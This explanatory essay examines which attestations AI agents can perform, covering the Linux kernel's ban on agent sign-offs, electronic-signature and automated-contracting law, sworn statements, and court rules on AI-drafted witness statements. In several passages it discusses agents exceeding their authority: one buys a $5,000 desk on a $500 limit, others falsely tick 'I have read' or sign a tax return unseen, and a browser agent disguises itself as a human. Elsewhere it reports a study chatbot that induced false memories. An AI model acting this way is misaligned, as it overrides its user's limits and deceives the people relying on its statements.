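# Signatures, certifications and sworn statements: which acts an AI agent should not perform

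## What does a signature or certificate add to a document?

A signature, an oath or a professional's seal changes what other people will do with a document, even though the text stays the same. For example, a bank lends on a signed mortgage deed but not on an unsigned one. These acts are attestations, in which someone vouches for something and others can hold that person to it. People have always let assistants do the work that comes before an attestation, such as gathering papers and drafting. AI agents now do much of that work. They are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks of several steps, such as filling in and submitting forms, with little or no supervision. An agent that can fill in a form can usually fill in the signature box too. Whether it should do so depends on what the signature adds, which differs from one document to the next.

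### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most web servers and every Android phone. Contributors send changes, called patches, to maintainers, the senior developers who decide what goes in. Each patch carries a line that says "Signed-off-by" followed by the contributor's name. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding that line because "only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin". According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule came out with Linux 7.0 in spring 2026, after the maintainers agreed at a summit in late 2025 that a human must answer for every patch.

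Under the *Developer Certificate of Origin* from the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports Linux kernel development, a contributor certifies one of three things: that they created at least part of the contribution and have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence; that it builds on earlier work which, "to the best of my knowledge", carries a suitable licence; or that they received it from someone who certified the same and have not changed it. The contributor also agrees that the project may keep a public record of the contribution, including their name, indefinitely. The Linux Foundation tells contributors that code without a proper sign-off cannot enter the main version of the kernel.

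The certificate concerns ownership of the code, not whether the code works. This concern goes back to a lawsuit in the early 2000s, when SCO Group claimed that its code had entered the Linux kernel without permission. According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, the maintainers responded by requiring contributors to state their right to submit code and by keeping a documented chain of who submitted which patch.

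The kernel's developers attach more duties to the same sign-off line when an AI system wrote the code. The human submitter must review all of the code, make sure that it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The agent may do nearly everything else. In the procedure for fixing bugs, it finds the fault, tries to build a small program that triggers it, writes and tests a fix, drafts the explanation and looks up which maintainers should receive it. But the agent must not sign, and it "must never send anything itself".

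A separate line, "Assisted-by", recorded that a tool had helped, and developers treated it very differently from the sign-off. The first draft of the policy, Sasha Levin's patch *agents: add legal requirements and agent attribution guidelines* (2025), would have had agents name themselves under "Co-developed-by", beside the human's sign-off. Linux 7.0 came with "Assisted-by" instead, followed by the tool's name and the model's version. By July 2026 some developers were complaining that this gave AI companies free advertising, and Jonathan Corbet's patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) proposed cutting the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags. About 10% of the 18,533 changes counted for Linux 7.3 carried one, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*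 (2026), although developers believed that AI use was far wider. By early November the documentation no longer included the section on the tag.

Laurent Pinchart (2026) objected in a reply to *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, pointing out that the kernel's other guidelines still asked contributors to disclose such tools. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) warned that a project may struggle to enforce its licence if it cannot tell which parts of its code humans wrote, because the US Copyright Office lets applicants claim only those parts. This worry is reasonable, but the tag was a poor remedy because it never marked which lines a machine had written, and most patches lacked it.

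The ban on machine sign-offs stayed in place throughout, even as AI-assisted fixes became more common (Linuxiac, *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm*, 2026). The developers could do without the tag because it only described how a patch was made, whereas a patch cannot be accepted without a sign-off.

Suppose an agent writes a ten-line fix and a maintainer receives two copies that differ only in the sign-off, one a developer's and the other the agent's. The maintainer may accept only the developer's copy. By signing off, the developer has certified that the code may lawfully enter the kernel and has taken on the duty to review it. If a licence claim or a run of bad patches follows, the maintainers know whom to ask and whose next patch to read with suspicion. With the agent's copy, no one has accepted that responsibility. The agent holds no rights in the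 code that it could license, owns nothing that a court could award to anyone, and has no career to damage. The company or person running it may have all of these, but has not signed.

### Content, grounds and liability

The example shows three parts of an attestation. The content is what the signer vouches for, here the right to submit the code. The grounds are what the signer claims to have seen, done or known that entitles them to vouch for it. Here, the signer claims to have written the code, to know of no licence problem, or to have received the code from someone who certified it. The liability is what the signer accepts if the content proves false or what they vouched for goes wrong. The certificate names no penalty, so the liability for a kernel patch comes mainly from the permanent public record and the duty to take full responsibility.

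Any one of these can fail while the others hold. If a developer signs off an agent's patch without reading it, the code may well have no licence problem, so the certified content would be true. But the grounds are missing, or at least the review that the kernel's rule requires, and the developer is still liable. If the agent types the developer's name without asking, the content may still be true, but the grounds are again missing and the liability is open to dispute. Much of the difficulty with AI agents and signatures comes from cases like these, where the document is correct but the attestation is defective in a way the reader cannot see.

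The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known answer to the question of why a formality should matter if the substance is right. "Consideration and Form" (1941), his article on why courts enforce some promises and not others, describes three functions of legal forms such as writing and the wax seal. A form provides evidence that a promise was made and of what it contained. It encourages caution, because a person who has to melt wax and press a seal into it has a moment to reconsider. It also gives people a recognised way to make a binding promise and gives judges a quick outward test of whether they did, which Fuller called the channelling function. He borrowed the German jurist Rudolf von Jhering's comparison of legal form to the stamp on a coin, which saves people from having to weigh the metal.

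The sign-off line serves all three functions. It is good evidence, because the project keeps it indefinitely and can trace any patch to a name. It is very good as a channel, because a maintainer can see at a glance whether a patch is ready to consider. It is weaker as a caution, because Git, the program that stores the kernel's history, adds the line for anyone who types a two-character option, which leaves less time to reconsider than sealing a document with hot wax did.

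If agents could sign, signatures would still provide evidence, and that evidence might improve, because a log of an agent's actions can show how a patch was made in far more detail than a name does. Signatures would also still serve the channelling function if maintainers agreed to accept the machine's mark. The cautionary function would be lost, because no person has to stop and think when a program signs. Liability, which Fuller's list does not cover separately, might be lost too. Fuller was writing about promises, where being bound is the purpose of the transaction and the form only helps achieve it. With a certificate, readers often want the liability itself, because it gives them a reason to believe the content.

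### Four things people do when they sign

"Signing" covers very different acts. A tenant who signs a lease is consenting to it, and usually owes the rent whether or not they read it. A witness who swears that a blue car went through a red light is testifying, and the statement is useful only if the witness has grounds for it, which means having been at the crossing.

A structural engineer who seals the drawings for a footbridge certifies that, in their professional judgement, the design is adequate. That judgement rests on the engineer's training and on work the engineer did or directed. A client who could check those grounds alone would not need the seal. A licensing officer who grants a restaurant permission to sell alcohol is making an official decision, not reporting a fact. The restaurant may sell alcohol because the officer granted the licence, using a power that a statute gave the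 office. A bystander who announced the same decision would not have given the restaurant permission, even if they knew the file better than the officer.

Real documents combine these functions. The kernel sign-off is mostly testimony about where code came from, but the signer also agrees to a public record of the contribution. For AI-written patches, it now also serves partly as an engineer's seal, because it implies that a competent person went through the code. The certificate's text states only part of what the sign-off now means.

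### Three reasons to require a person

People give three kinds of reason for keeping an attestation away from machines, and they often give them all at once.

Some acts are human by definition because they state a fact about a person, and they are false or empty if no person did the thing. For example, "I reviewed this patch", over a developer's name, is false if only an agent reviewed it, however good the review was. Other acts are human by rule, because a law or a professional body reserves them for people, though it could open them to machines. People keep still other acts for themselves out of prudence, because they think a human check makes errors rarer or easier to correct.

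The kernel rule falls under all three. The submitter's review is human by definition, since an agent cannot make it true that a person read the code. The statement that only humans can "legally certify" is largely a matter of rule. The certificate is a private text, first published in 2004, and the project could write another that an agent could complete truthfully. It might state that a certain model produced the patch and that a search found no matching code under another licence. Maintainers might find such a statement useful, but even on theories of assertion that allow a machine to vouch for something, they would have no person to hold accountable for it. Theorists of accountability disagree about whether that person has to be the one who signs.

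Other projects have set different rules. Gentoo, another Linux project, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, a separate operating system, treats such code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, dismisses such bans and says developers should understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. His position supports the sign-off rule, since a human must still understand the patch, but rejects most other rules.

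The prudential reason for requiring a human check is to save maintainers' time. Many of the unverified bug reports they receive turn out to be invalid, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* describes the general concern that tools can increase the volume of contributions while reviewers remain scarce. A submitter who must read each patch before sending it will send patches more slowly and should catch some of the bad ones. If agents' own tests came to screen out bad patches more reliably than human submitters do, this reason would no longer support the human check, and the rule would have to rest on the other two reasons.

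It helps to know the main reason an AI agent should not perform a given act, because that reason determines what would have to change before it could. Better software can remove a prudential reason, but a rule applies until whoever made it amends it. If an act is human by definition, the only way to let a machine make the attestation is to rewrite it so that it makes a different claim.

### How much work involves such acts

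Attestations are common in some jobs and rare in others. The nearest thing to a measurement is the Agent Delegability Index, introduced in October 2026 in *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026). Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated how much of each of 18,796 work tasks an AI agent could take over, using task descriptions from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. The models also marked what stood in the way. One of the marks, "accountability", meant that law, licence or liability requires a human to perform the task or sign for it.

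When tasks were weighted by importance and frequency, the accountability mark covered 44.8% of professionals' work, 40.0% of technicians', 35.5% of managers' and 10.8% of clerical workers'. Clerical work also had by far the largest share of tasks an agent could finish alone, which Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño attribute partly to how rarely clerical tasks carry the mark. Their example of the opposite case is radiology, where a model can halve the time a report takes but cannot sign it.

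These numbers are ratings by two models from one company. In a modest check against people, a group led by Jiménez Londoño, with student raters, rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. They gave the same level of delegation as the models' consensus on 71% of the tasks. Allowing for chance and for how far apart the ratings were, agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The check covered how much of a task an agent could take over, but not the accountability marks. The human raters judged that an agent could complete 50 of the tasks from start to finish, but the models rated 42 of those as still needing a person to do an essential step or check the result.

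The roughly four-to-one ratio between professionals and clerks is probably more reliable than either figure. The 44.8% is a rough guide to how much professional work involves an attestation, because the mark also covers tasks that a licensed person must carry out but nobody signs. The mark also combines law with liability, so the figure doesn't show how much of that work a legislature could open to agents by amending a statute.

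## When may software sign a contract for someone?

In the United States, a program has been able to commit its user to a contract since about 2000, even if no one reviews the individual deal. Consent is the easiest attestation to delegate because it makes almost no claim about what the signer has seen or checked. A company that agrees to buy 40 chairs takes on a debt, which is equally real whether an employee or a program placed the order. The main legal question is who owes it.

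### The American rules

Most of the relevant rules come from two statutes. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), published in 1999 by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, is a model text for state legislatures. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), enacted in 2000, has similar rules.

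Under UETA, an electronic signature is a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A name typed in an email or a click on "I agree" can qualify. Courts have accepted some fax letterheads as signatures and rejected others, depending on whether the sender meant to sign. A "person" may be an individual, a company or a government agency, but not a program.

The law covers programs under a separate term, "electronic agent", which means a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a record "without review or action by an individual". E-SIGN's definition, as published on the US government's govinfo site, adds "at the time of the action or response", so a program should still count if someone checked its instructions beforehand. Lawyers generally think that today's AI agents fit. The law firm Baker McKenzie finds the federal definition broad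 enough to cover them, and DLA Piper's newsletter *Digital Transformation* (2025) describes both statutes as flexible enough to accommodate them.

Under Section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual, as happens when someone buys a book from a website. States enacted this section largely unchanged, and the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* has the same wording.

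Under section 9, a record or signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gives three examples in which the signature is the buyer's: the buyer types their name on an emailed purchase order, an employee types it with the buyer's permission, or the buyer's computer issues an order bearing the name when stock runs low. The Conference wanted to ensure that a signature was attributed to the person operating or programming the machine, not to the machine itself. Strictly speaking, then, American law treats a contract signature produced by software as its user's, never as the software's own.

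In the third example, the computer orders goods "within particular parameters". This condition matters for AI agents, and the drafters gave no example of a computer that ordered outside its parameters. E-SIGN leaves the same question open. As Baker McKenzie notes, a contract can't be challenged under E-SIGN just because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but courts have to work out when it is.

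### Whose intent counts when nobody looks?

A signature requires intent, even when no person looked at the deal. The UETA drafters located that intent in the programming and use of the machine. A car maker that sets its computer to order brake pads whenever stock drops has agreed in advance to a whole class of orders. Contract law allows this because it goes by outward signs of agreement, not private thoughts. In the same way, an employer can be bound by an office manager's order for paper without having thought about that order.

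The car maker in 1999 both programmed the machine and used it, but with an AI agent, a developer builds the system and a customer uses it. Proskauer points out that their intentions can differ, for example if the developer has steered the agent towards a preferred retailer. Use should still be enough to bind the customer to the retailer, because the customer chose to send the agent shopping and the developer is not a party to the sale. The steering matters more if the customer later complains to the developer. The drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and write their own instructions, but they left it to courts to adapt the definition.

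In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to identify the state of mind behind an automated contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut its platform off from outside prices, and most of the offers to trade disappeared. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program whose fallback price for such moments was 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software then closed out the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, and bought ether for them at that price. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

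Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had traded by mistake and B2C2 knew it. No human at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the majority asked what the programmer had known or believed between writing the program and the trades. They considered whether he had set the fallback price expecting that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and intending to profit from that. They found that he had not, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine undo them.

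The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it did only what its author had set it to do. Their test is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. An engineer at an AI company has no beliefs about a particular customer's furniture, and the customer who wrote the prompt may have none about the price. A court could treat the customer as the programmer, though it would have much less to examine in a one-line prompt than in a pricing formula. Mance's approach works better here, because a court can assess the deal from outside without having to find someone who foresaw it.

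### European signatures and seals

Unlike American law, the European Union's 2014 regulation on electronic identification and signatures (eIDAS) defines a signatory as a natural person (Article 3). A company cannot sign, so it uses an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from the company and that nobody has altered it since.

Article 26 sets the conditions for an "advanced" signature. It must be uniquely linked to the signatory, identify them, and reveal any later change to the document. The signatory must also create it with data, in practice a cryptographic key, that they can keep under their sole control "with a high level of confidence". The parallel rule for company seals requires control, but not sole control. A "qualified" signature, which has the legal effect of a handwritten one, meets the same conditions as an advanced signature and also uses certified equipment and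 a certificate from an approved provider.

The text would therefore allow a purchasing agent to apply its company's seal to thousands of orders a day. The legal case is weaker when a person gives an agent their own signing key. The person doesn't have to hold the key to control it, since the EU already allows a service provider to store the key and use it when the signatory approves on a phone. But if the agent may use the key without the person approving each signature, it is doubtful that the person still has sole control.

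The EU's requirement that a signatory be a natural person stops fewer deals than it might seem to, because the regulation leaves the validity of contracts to national law and most everyday contracts need no particular form of signature. A French shopper's agent can therefore buy a sofa. The restriction applies where national law requires handwriting or its equivalent, as German law does for a clause that limits an employment contract to a fixed term. Signing under the regulation is an act that is human by rule. If the EU had defined "signatory" as broadly as UETA defines "person", the same chair order would carry the company's signature, and delivery of the chairs would be unaffected.

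### The UN model law

International rules have moved closer to the American position and refer to the user more explicitly. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UNCITRAL 2025). Under Article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no natural person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to the procedure the parties agreed on or, if they agreed on none, to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome alone is not enough to deny attribution. The Model Law also covers non-deterministic systems, whereas the Singapore judges considered a deterministic program.

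Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This resembles Mance's approach, since both depend on what the other side should have realised about the deal.

Few countries, if any, have enacted the model law so far. UNCITRAL's (2026) status table of 1 September has no column for it, and the newest model law shown dates from 2022. An act printed in the Government Gazette of Mauritius (2026) in May recognises contracts formed through "automated message systems", but that phrase comes from a UN convention of 2005, so the act may be based more on the older text. The Commonwealth may spread the new rules faster. Its 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade includes automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law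 Journal, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes it as a way to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts. Over 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 electronic commerce law, according to Slaw, so slow early adoption of the new one does not mean much.

### A $5,000 desk on a $500 limit

Suppose a user in Ohio tells an AI agent to buy a desk for up to $500 and gives it a saved card and the login to a furniture shop's website. The agent buys a desk at its ordinary price of $5,000. Proskauer discusses a similar case in which a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair for £250.

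Under section 14, the user cannot avoid the contract by arguing that no human was involved. The dispute is about whether the order was the user's act. The nearest guide is the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, but it is only an analogy because an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot owe its user duties.

A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal has allowed, which here means spending up to $500. But an agent can also have apparent authority, if the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. The shop saw the right login, a working card and the user's home address, but not the limit. A court would probably hold the user to the order, much as it would hold an employer who gave an assistant a company card and told only the assistant the limit. The answer would change if the shop had known about the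 $500 limit, perhaps because the agent presented a signed spending mandate.

UETA's section on correcting errors fits this user badly. Under section 10, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a shop's program may cancel if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must tell the shop promptly, return the goods as the shop reasonably instructs, and not have benefited from them. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws confines this rule to human mistakes and leaves a program's own mistake, which it calls a "system error", to the general law of mistake. Oddly, someone who buys the $5,000 desk by clicking the wrong button on a page with no confirmation step can cancel on those conditions, but can't use the rule if their agent clicks the same button.

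A prior agreement could help the user. If the user and the shop had agreed to confirm large orders by text message, and the user followed that procedure but the shop skipped the message that would have exposed the error, the user could cancel.

That leaves the ordinary law of mistake. When only one party is mistaken, American courts will usually release that party only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A shop that sells a $5,000 desk for $5,000 has no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent had offered $5,000 for a desk worth $500, the user would have a much better case.

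Article 8 of the UN model law would probably give the same result, for the same reason. Its first condition may also become harder to meet as more people learn that AI agents overspend, because users will have a weaker argument that they could not reasonably have expected it.

So the user probably owes the shop $5,000, unless its returns policy allows a refund. An employer could try to recover the difference from the assistant who ignored the limit, but the user of an AI agent has to turn to the developer, whose terms of service often disclaim responsibility. Proskauer found that under the terms for early AI devices, users also agreed to cover claims against the company. A court might refuse to enforce such terms if they are unconscionable or if the developer hid them. Baker McKenzie reports that under a California law passed in 2025, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system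 cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The developer can still dispute causation, or blame the user for handing over a card without a spending cap.

It is sensible for the user to bear the loss rather than the shop, because the user chose the tool and could have given it a card with a $500 limit, whereas the shop had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. It is harder to defend putting the loss on the user rather than the developer. The developer knows far more about how often the agent ignores instructions, and could make it ask before any purchase above the stated limit. Contract terms that put the whole loss on the user give the developer less reason to add that safeguard.

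### Agents that accept terms

Buying a desk online also means accepting the shop's terms, which often nobody on the buyer's side reads. US courts generally enforce online terms if the site gave reasonable notice of them and the customer did something to show agreement. They have said little so far about how this applies when the customer uses an AI agent. A shop could argue that notice was better than usual, because an agent that reads the whole page will find a link that most people would miss. The customer could reply that no person had any notice. Section 14 of UETA favours the shop because it expressly allows for contracts whose terms no individual knew about, but the customer could still challenge particular terms as unfair.

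Website operators can also refuse to deal with agents. Baker McKenzie describes a lawsuit by a large online marketplace against the developer of an AI browser agent. The marketplace accused the developer of entering password-protected parts of its site through customers' accounts and disguising the agent's activity as human browsing. The trial judge ordered the developer to stop, finding that the marketplace would probably succeed under federal and Californian computer-access laws, but the order is on hold during an appeal. At that stage, the judge did not accept that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to be on the site. The case is about access, not contract, but it suggests that a user's authority may not be enough to let an agent buy through a website.

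Accepting terms can involve stating a fact as well as giving consent. Many sites have a box marked "I have read and agree to the terms". If an agent ticks it for a user who never saw the terms, the agreement can still be binding, but the statement about reading is false, as it is for many people who tick the box themselves. This hardly matters when buying a desk, but a false statement can matter a great deal when applying for life insurance, where an applicant may have to state that they have not smoked for five years. An agent can commit the applicant to paying the premiums, but its only grounds for the statement about smoking are what the applicant told it, and the insurer may refuse to pay a claim if the statement is false.

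### What the statutes leave out

Both American statutes exclude certain documents, mostly for reasons other than a need for a person's own judgement. The federal list, on govinfo, is longer.

| Document | Excluded by | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wills and trusts created by a will | UETA and E-SIGN | People make them alone, not as part of a transaction |
| Adoption, divorce and other family-law documents | E-SIGN | Serious consequences, and an area that states govern |
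| Court orders, notices and filings | E-SIGN | Courts set their own procedures |
| Notices of eviction, foreclosure, utility cut-off, lost health or life insurance, or a dangerous product | E-SIGN | The recipient might miss an email |
| Papers that travel with hazardous materials | E-SIGN | Handlers may need them on the spot |
| Cheques and most other matters under the Uniform Commercial Code | UETA and E-SIGN | Payment systems involve many parties and have their own rules |

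The exclusions concern only the medium of a document. They don't stop a utility company's computer from selecting a household for disconnection and printing the letter without anyone looking at the file. But E-SIGN doesn't make an emailed notice valid where state law requires paper. This exclusion protects the person who receives the notice.

Congress also treated all the federal exceptions as precautions. It told the Commerce Department to review within three years whether they were still "necessary for the protection of consumers", and allowed federal agencies to lift any that were not. That test applied to wills and adoption papers as well as eviction notices. UETA's drafters considered and rejected further exclusions for powers of attorney and land sales. For documents that need a notary, UETA allows an electronic signature but keeps the other requirements of notarial law.

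States have been allowing electronic signatures on more of these personal documents. DLA Piper reports that by mid-2025, Colorado, Illinois, Oklahoma, Washington and North Dakota had adopted a uniform act for electronic trusts and powers of attorney, and Missouri's legislature had passed it. A person in Colorado can now sign a trust electronically but still has to decide who gets the money.

A better test of whether an act needs personal judgement is whether someone may appoint another human to do it. People can authorise a friend to sell their house, and a program can often fill the friend's role. But common-law countries generally do not let the holder of a power of attorney make a will for the person who granted it. An AI agent could not make one either, even if every state accepted electronic wills. English judges, however, can approve a will for someone who has lost the capacity to make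 one.

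## Who can swear to a fact, and why must a notary be a person?

People can have software agree to a contract for them, but it can't supply their memory of a car crash. A sworn statement helps a court because the person making it was in a position to know the facts, and because the state can punish that person for lying. If an AI agent makes the statement in that person's name, the court loses the person's knowledge and may also lose the threat of punishment.

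### How a sworn statement works

Suppose a pedestrian sees a car go through a red light and hit a cyclist. To testify about the crash in a US federal trial, the pedestrian must satisfy two of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Rule 602 requires personal knowledge, so there must be some evidence that the pedestrian perceived the crash. The pedestrian's own account of standing at the crossing is enough. Rule 603 requires the pedestrian to swear to tell the truth, or to affirm it if they prefer not to swear, in a form designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience.

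Courts also take written evidence, such as affidavits, which are statements of fact sworn before an authorised officer, often a notary. In 1976 Congress made the officer unnecessary for most federal purposes. Under section 1746 of title 28 of the US Code, a signed and dated statement has the same force as an affidavit if the signer declares it true "under penalty of perjury". The exceptions include oaths of office and depositions, in which lawyers question a witness before trial. Civil courts in England and Wales have also largely replaced affidavits with witness statements, which end in a signed statement of truth.

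Perjury carries up to five years in federal prison. Prosecutors have to prove that the witness stated something important to the case without believing it, so an honest mistake about the colour of the car is not perjury. But if the pedestrian was at home and pieced the story together from neighbours, swearing "I saw the blue car go through the red light" can be perjury even if the car did go through the light, because the pedestrian is lying about having seen it.

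By definition, therefore, only a human can swear "I saw", however accurately an AI agent can analyse video of the crossing. A lawyer standing in for the witness can't swear to the crash either, even after reading every document in the case.

Most people will meet this problem on forms rather than in court. American taxpayers declare under penalties of perjury that they have examined their return and believe it is correct. An agent can collect the payslips and fill in every box, but if it also enters the taxpayer's electronic signature without showing them the return, the statement that they examined it is false. The taxpayer probably hasn't committed perjury, because they didn't knowingly state anything false, but they still owe any unpaid tax. A taxpayer who told the agent to sign without showing them the return has a weaker defence, because they knew they wouldn't examine it.

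### How machine records reach a court

A traffic camera at the same crossing takes no oath, and courts admit its footage under different rules. The hearsay rule, which excludes many statements made outside court, covers statements by people. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to the output of AI systems. The remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, which is impossible when a program produced it.

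Whoever offers the footage must authenticate it, which means giving the court enough evidence to find that it is what they claim. Under Rule 901 they can do this by describing how the system works and showing that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person do so in a written certificate. So a person often vouches for the camera's evidence too, but the technician certifies how the camera works and makes no claim about the colour of the light.

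This arrangement suits cameras and clocks but works less well when a machine's output resembles an expert's opinion. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a facial recognition match, presented in court by someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. That person can swear that they ran the program and that it displayed a match, but they have no basis for swearing that the match is right. A human expert who gave the same opinion would have to show under Rule 702 that it rested on sufficient data and reliable methods. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies if no expert testifies, and a certificate under Rule 902(13) shows only that the output is authentic.

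The committee's proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the standard for expert testimony. From August 2025 to February 2026, the committee took public comments on a draft. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, found the draft too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

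In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but did not put the new version forward. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and studies that show a low error rate. A machine's findings could then reach a jury without any person vouching for the method in court. The committee was uneasy about this and suggested that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

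Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of Rule 707 was at least three years away. At the time, the committee planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's whole effort to write rules for AI.

The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. A party who alleges that AI fabricated a recording would first have to produce evidence of this, and the other side would then have to prove that the recording is more likely than not authentic. Of 931 judges who answered a survey, only 15 had seen a party challenge evidence as a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

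The survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to get someone indicted. The government later dropped the case, and a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material, but the case illustrates why courts care who supplied a recording, since the informant was someone they could punish.

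### Two courts' rules on a witness's own words

Witnesses do not always write the statements they swear to. Courts disagree about how much of the writing an AI system may do, and the Australian state of New South Wales has one of the strictest rules.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales' Practice Note SC Gen 23, which took effect on 3 February 2025, prohibits using generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit, witness statement or character reference, or to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. An affidavit must also state that nobody used generative AI in these ways. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted the same rules from the same day, and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) did so from January 2026.

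A lawyer in Sydney can use an AI system for preparation, such as drawing up a chronology, summarising transcripts or listing possible witnesses. The ban also doesn't cover tools that only correct spelling or grammar, transcribe speech or translate. An agent could therefore read 4,000 emails and work out which meetings to ask a witness about, as long as the account of those meetings comes from the witness.

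England and Wales may adopt something similar. In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts there, published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. In it, a working group led by the judge Colin Birss proposed that lawyers declare that AI has not generated the content of a trial witness statement, including by rephrasing it. The proposed wording closely follows the Australian rule, but the scheme is narrower.

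| | New South Wales | England and Wales (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | All affidavits, witness statements and character references | Trial witness statements prepared with a lawyer |
| Who declares that AI did not write it | The witness, in the document | The lawyer |
| Statements for earlier hearings | Same rule | No new rule if the document names the responsible lawyer |
| Experts' reports | The expert needs the court's permission, then must disclose how they used AI | The expert explains how they used AI and names the tools |

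The English group chose the better person to make the declaration. A witness whose solicitor typed up the statement may not know what software the solicitor used, so the Australian rule can make witnesses swear to something outside their personal knowledge.

The group also discussed translations, which a translator must currently certify as accurate. It asked whether parties should be able to file a machine translation if they name the tool, since the other side would have the original text and could check it too. This would replace the translator's attestation with a disclosure requirement that a machine translation can meet. Disclosure can work for translations because the reader can compare them with the original, whereas nobody can check a witness's statement against the witness's memory.

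In early November, Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, described English recommendations on witness statements, expert evidence and people who represent themselves. The interim report had left out that last group, so Carolino may have been describing the final report. In mid-November, though, the Civil Justice Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed only the interim report.

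### Lawyers already write witness statements

One objection to both regimes is that a lawyer often writes a witness's "own words". In the English business courts, a lawyer may take "primary responsibility for drafting" a trial statement. If a solicitor may turn a rambling interview into an orderly statement, it seems arbitrary to forbid software from doing the same.

The usual reply is that solicitors work under constraints. Under those courts' rules, the draft must not go beyond the notes or recording of what the witness said, and the solicitor must avoid leading questions and sign a certificate. A judge can ask the solicitor where a sentence came from, and a regulator can discipline a solicitor who invented it. These constraints are a good reason to require a responsible lawyer, but they don't justify banning AI drafting, because a solicitor could check an AI draft against the notes and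 sign the same certificate.

People who read a fluent account of an event they half remember may come to remember it that way and then swear to it sincerely. In 2024, Samantha Chan and colleagues at MIT tested a related risk by showing 200 people a video of a robbery and comparing different ways of questioning them about it. A chatbot built on a language model, which asked some misleading questions and affirmed the wrong answers, produced over three times as many false memories as no questioning, and about 1.7 times as many as the same misleading questions in a written survey. This shows that a witness's sincerity is a poor safeguard once software has suggested an answer. However, the researchers had set the chatbot up to mislead, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary drafting tool.

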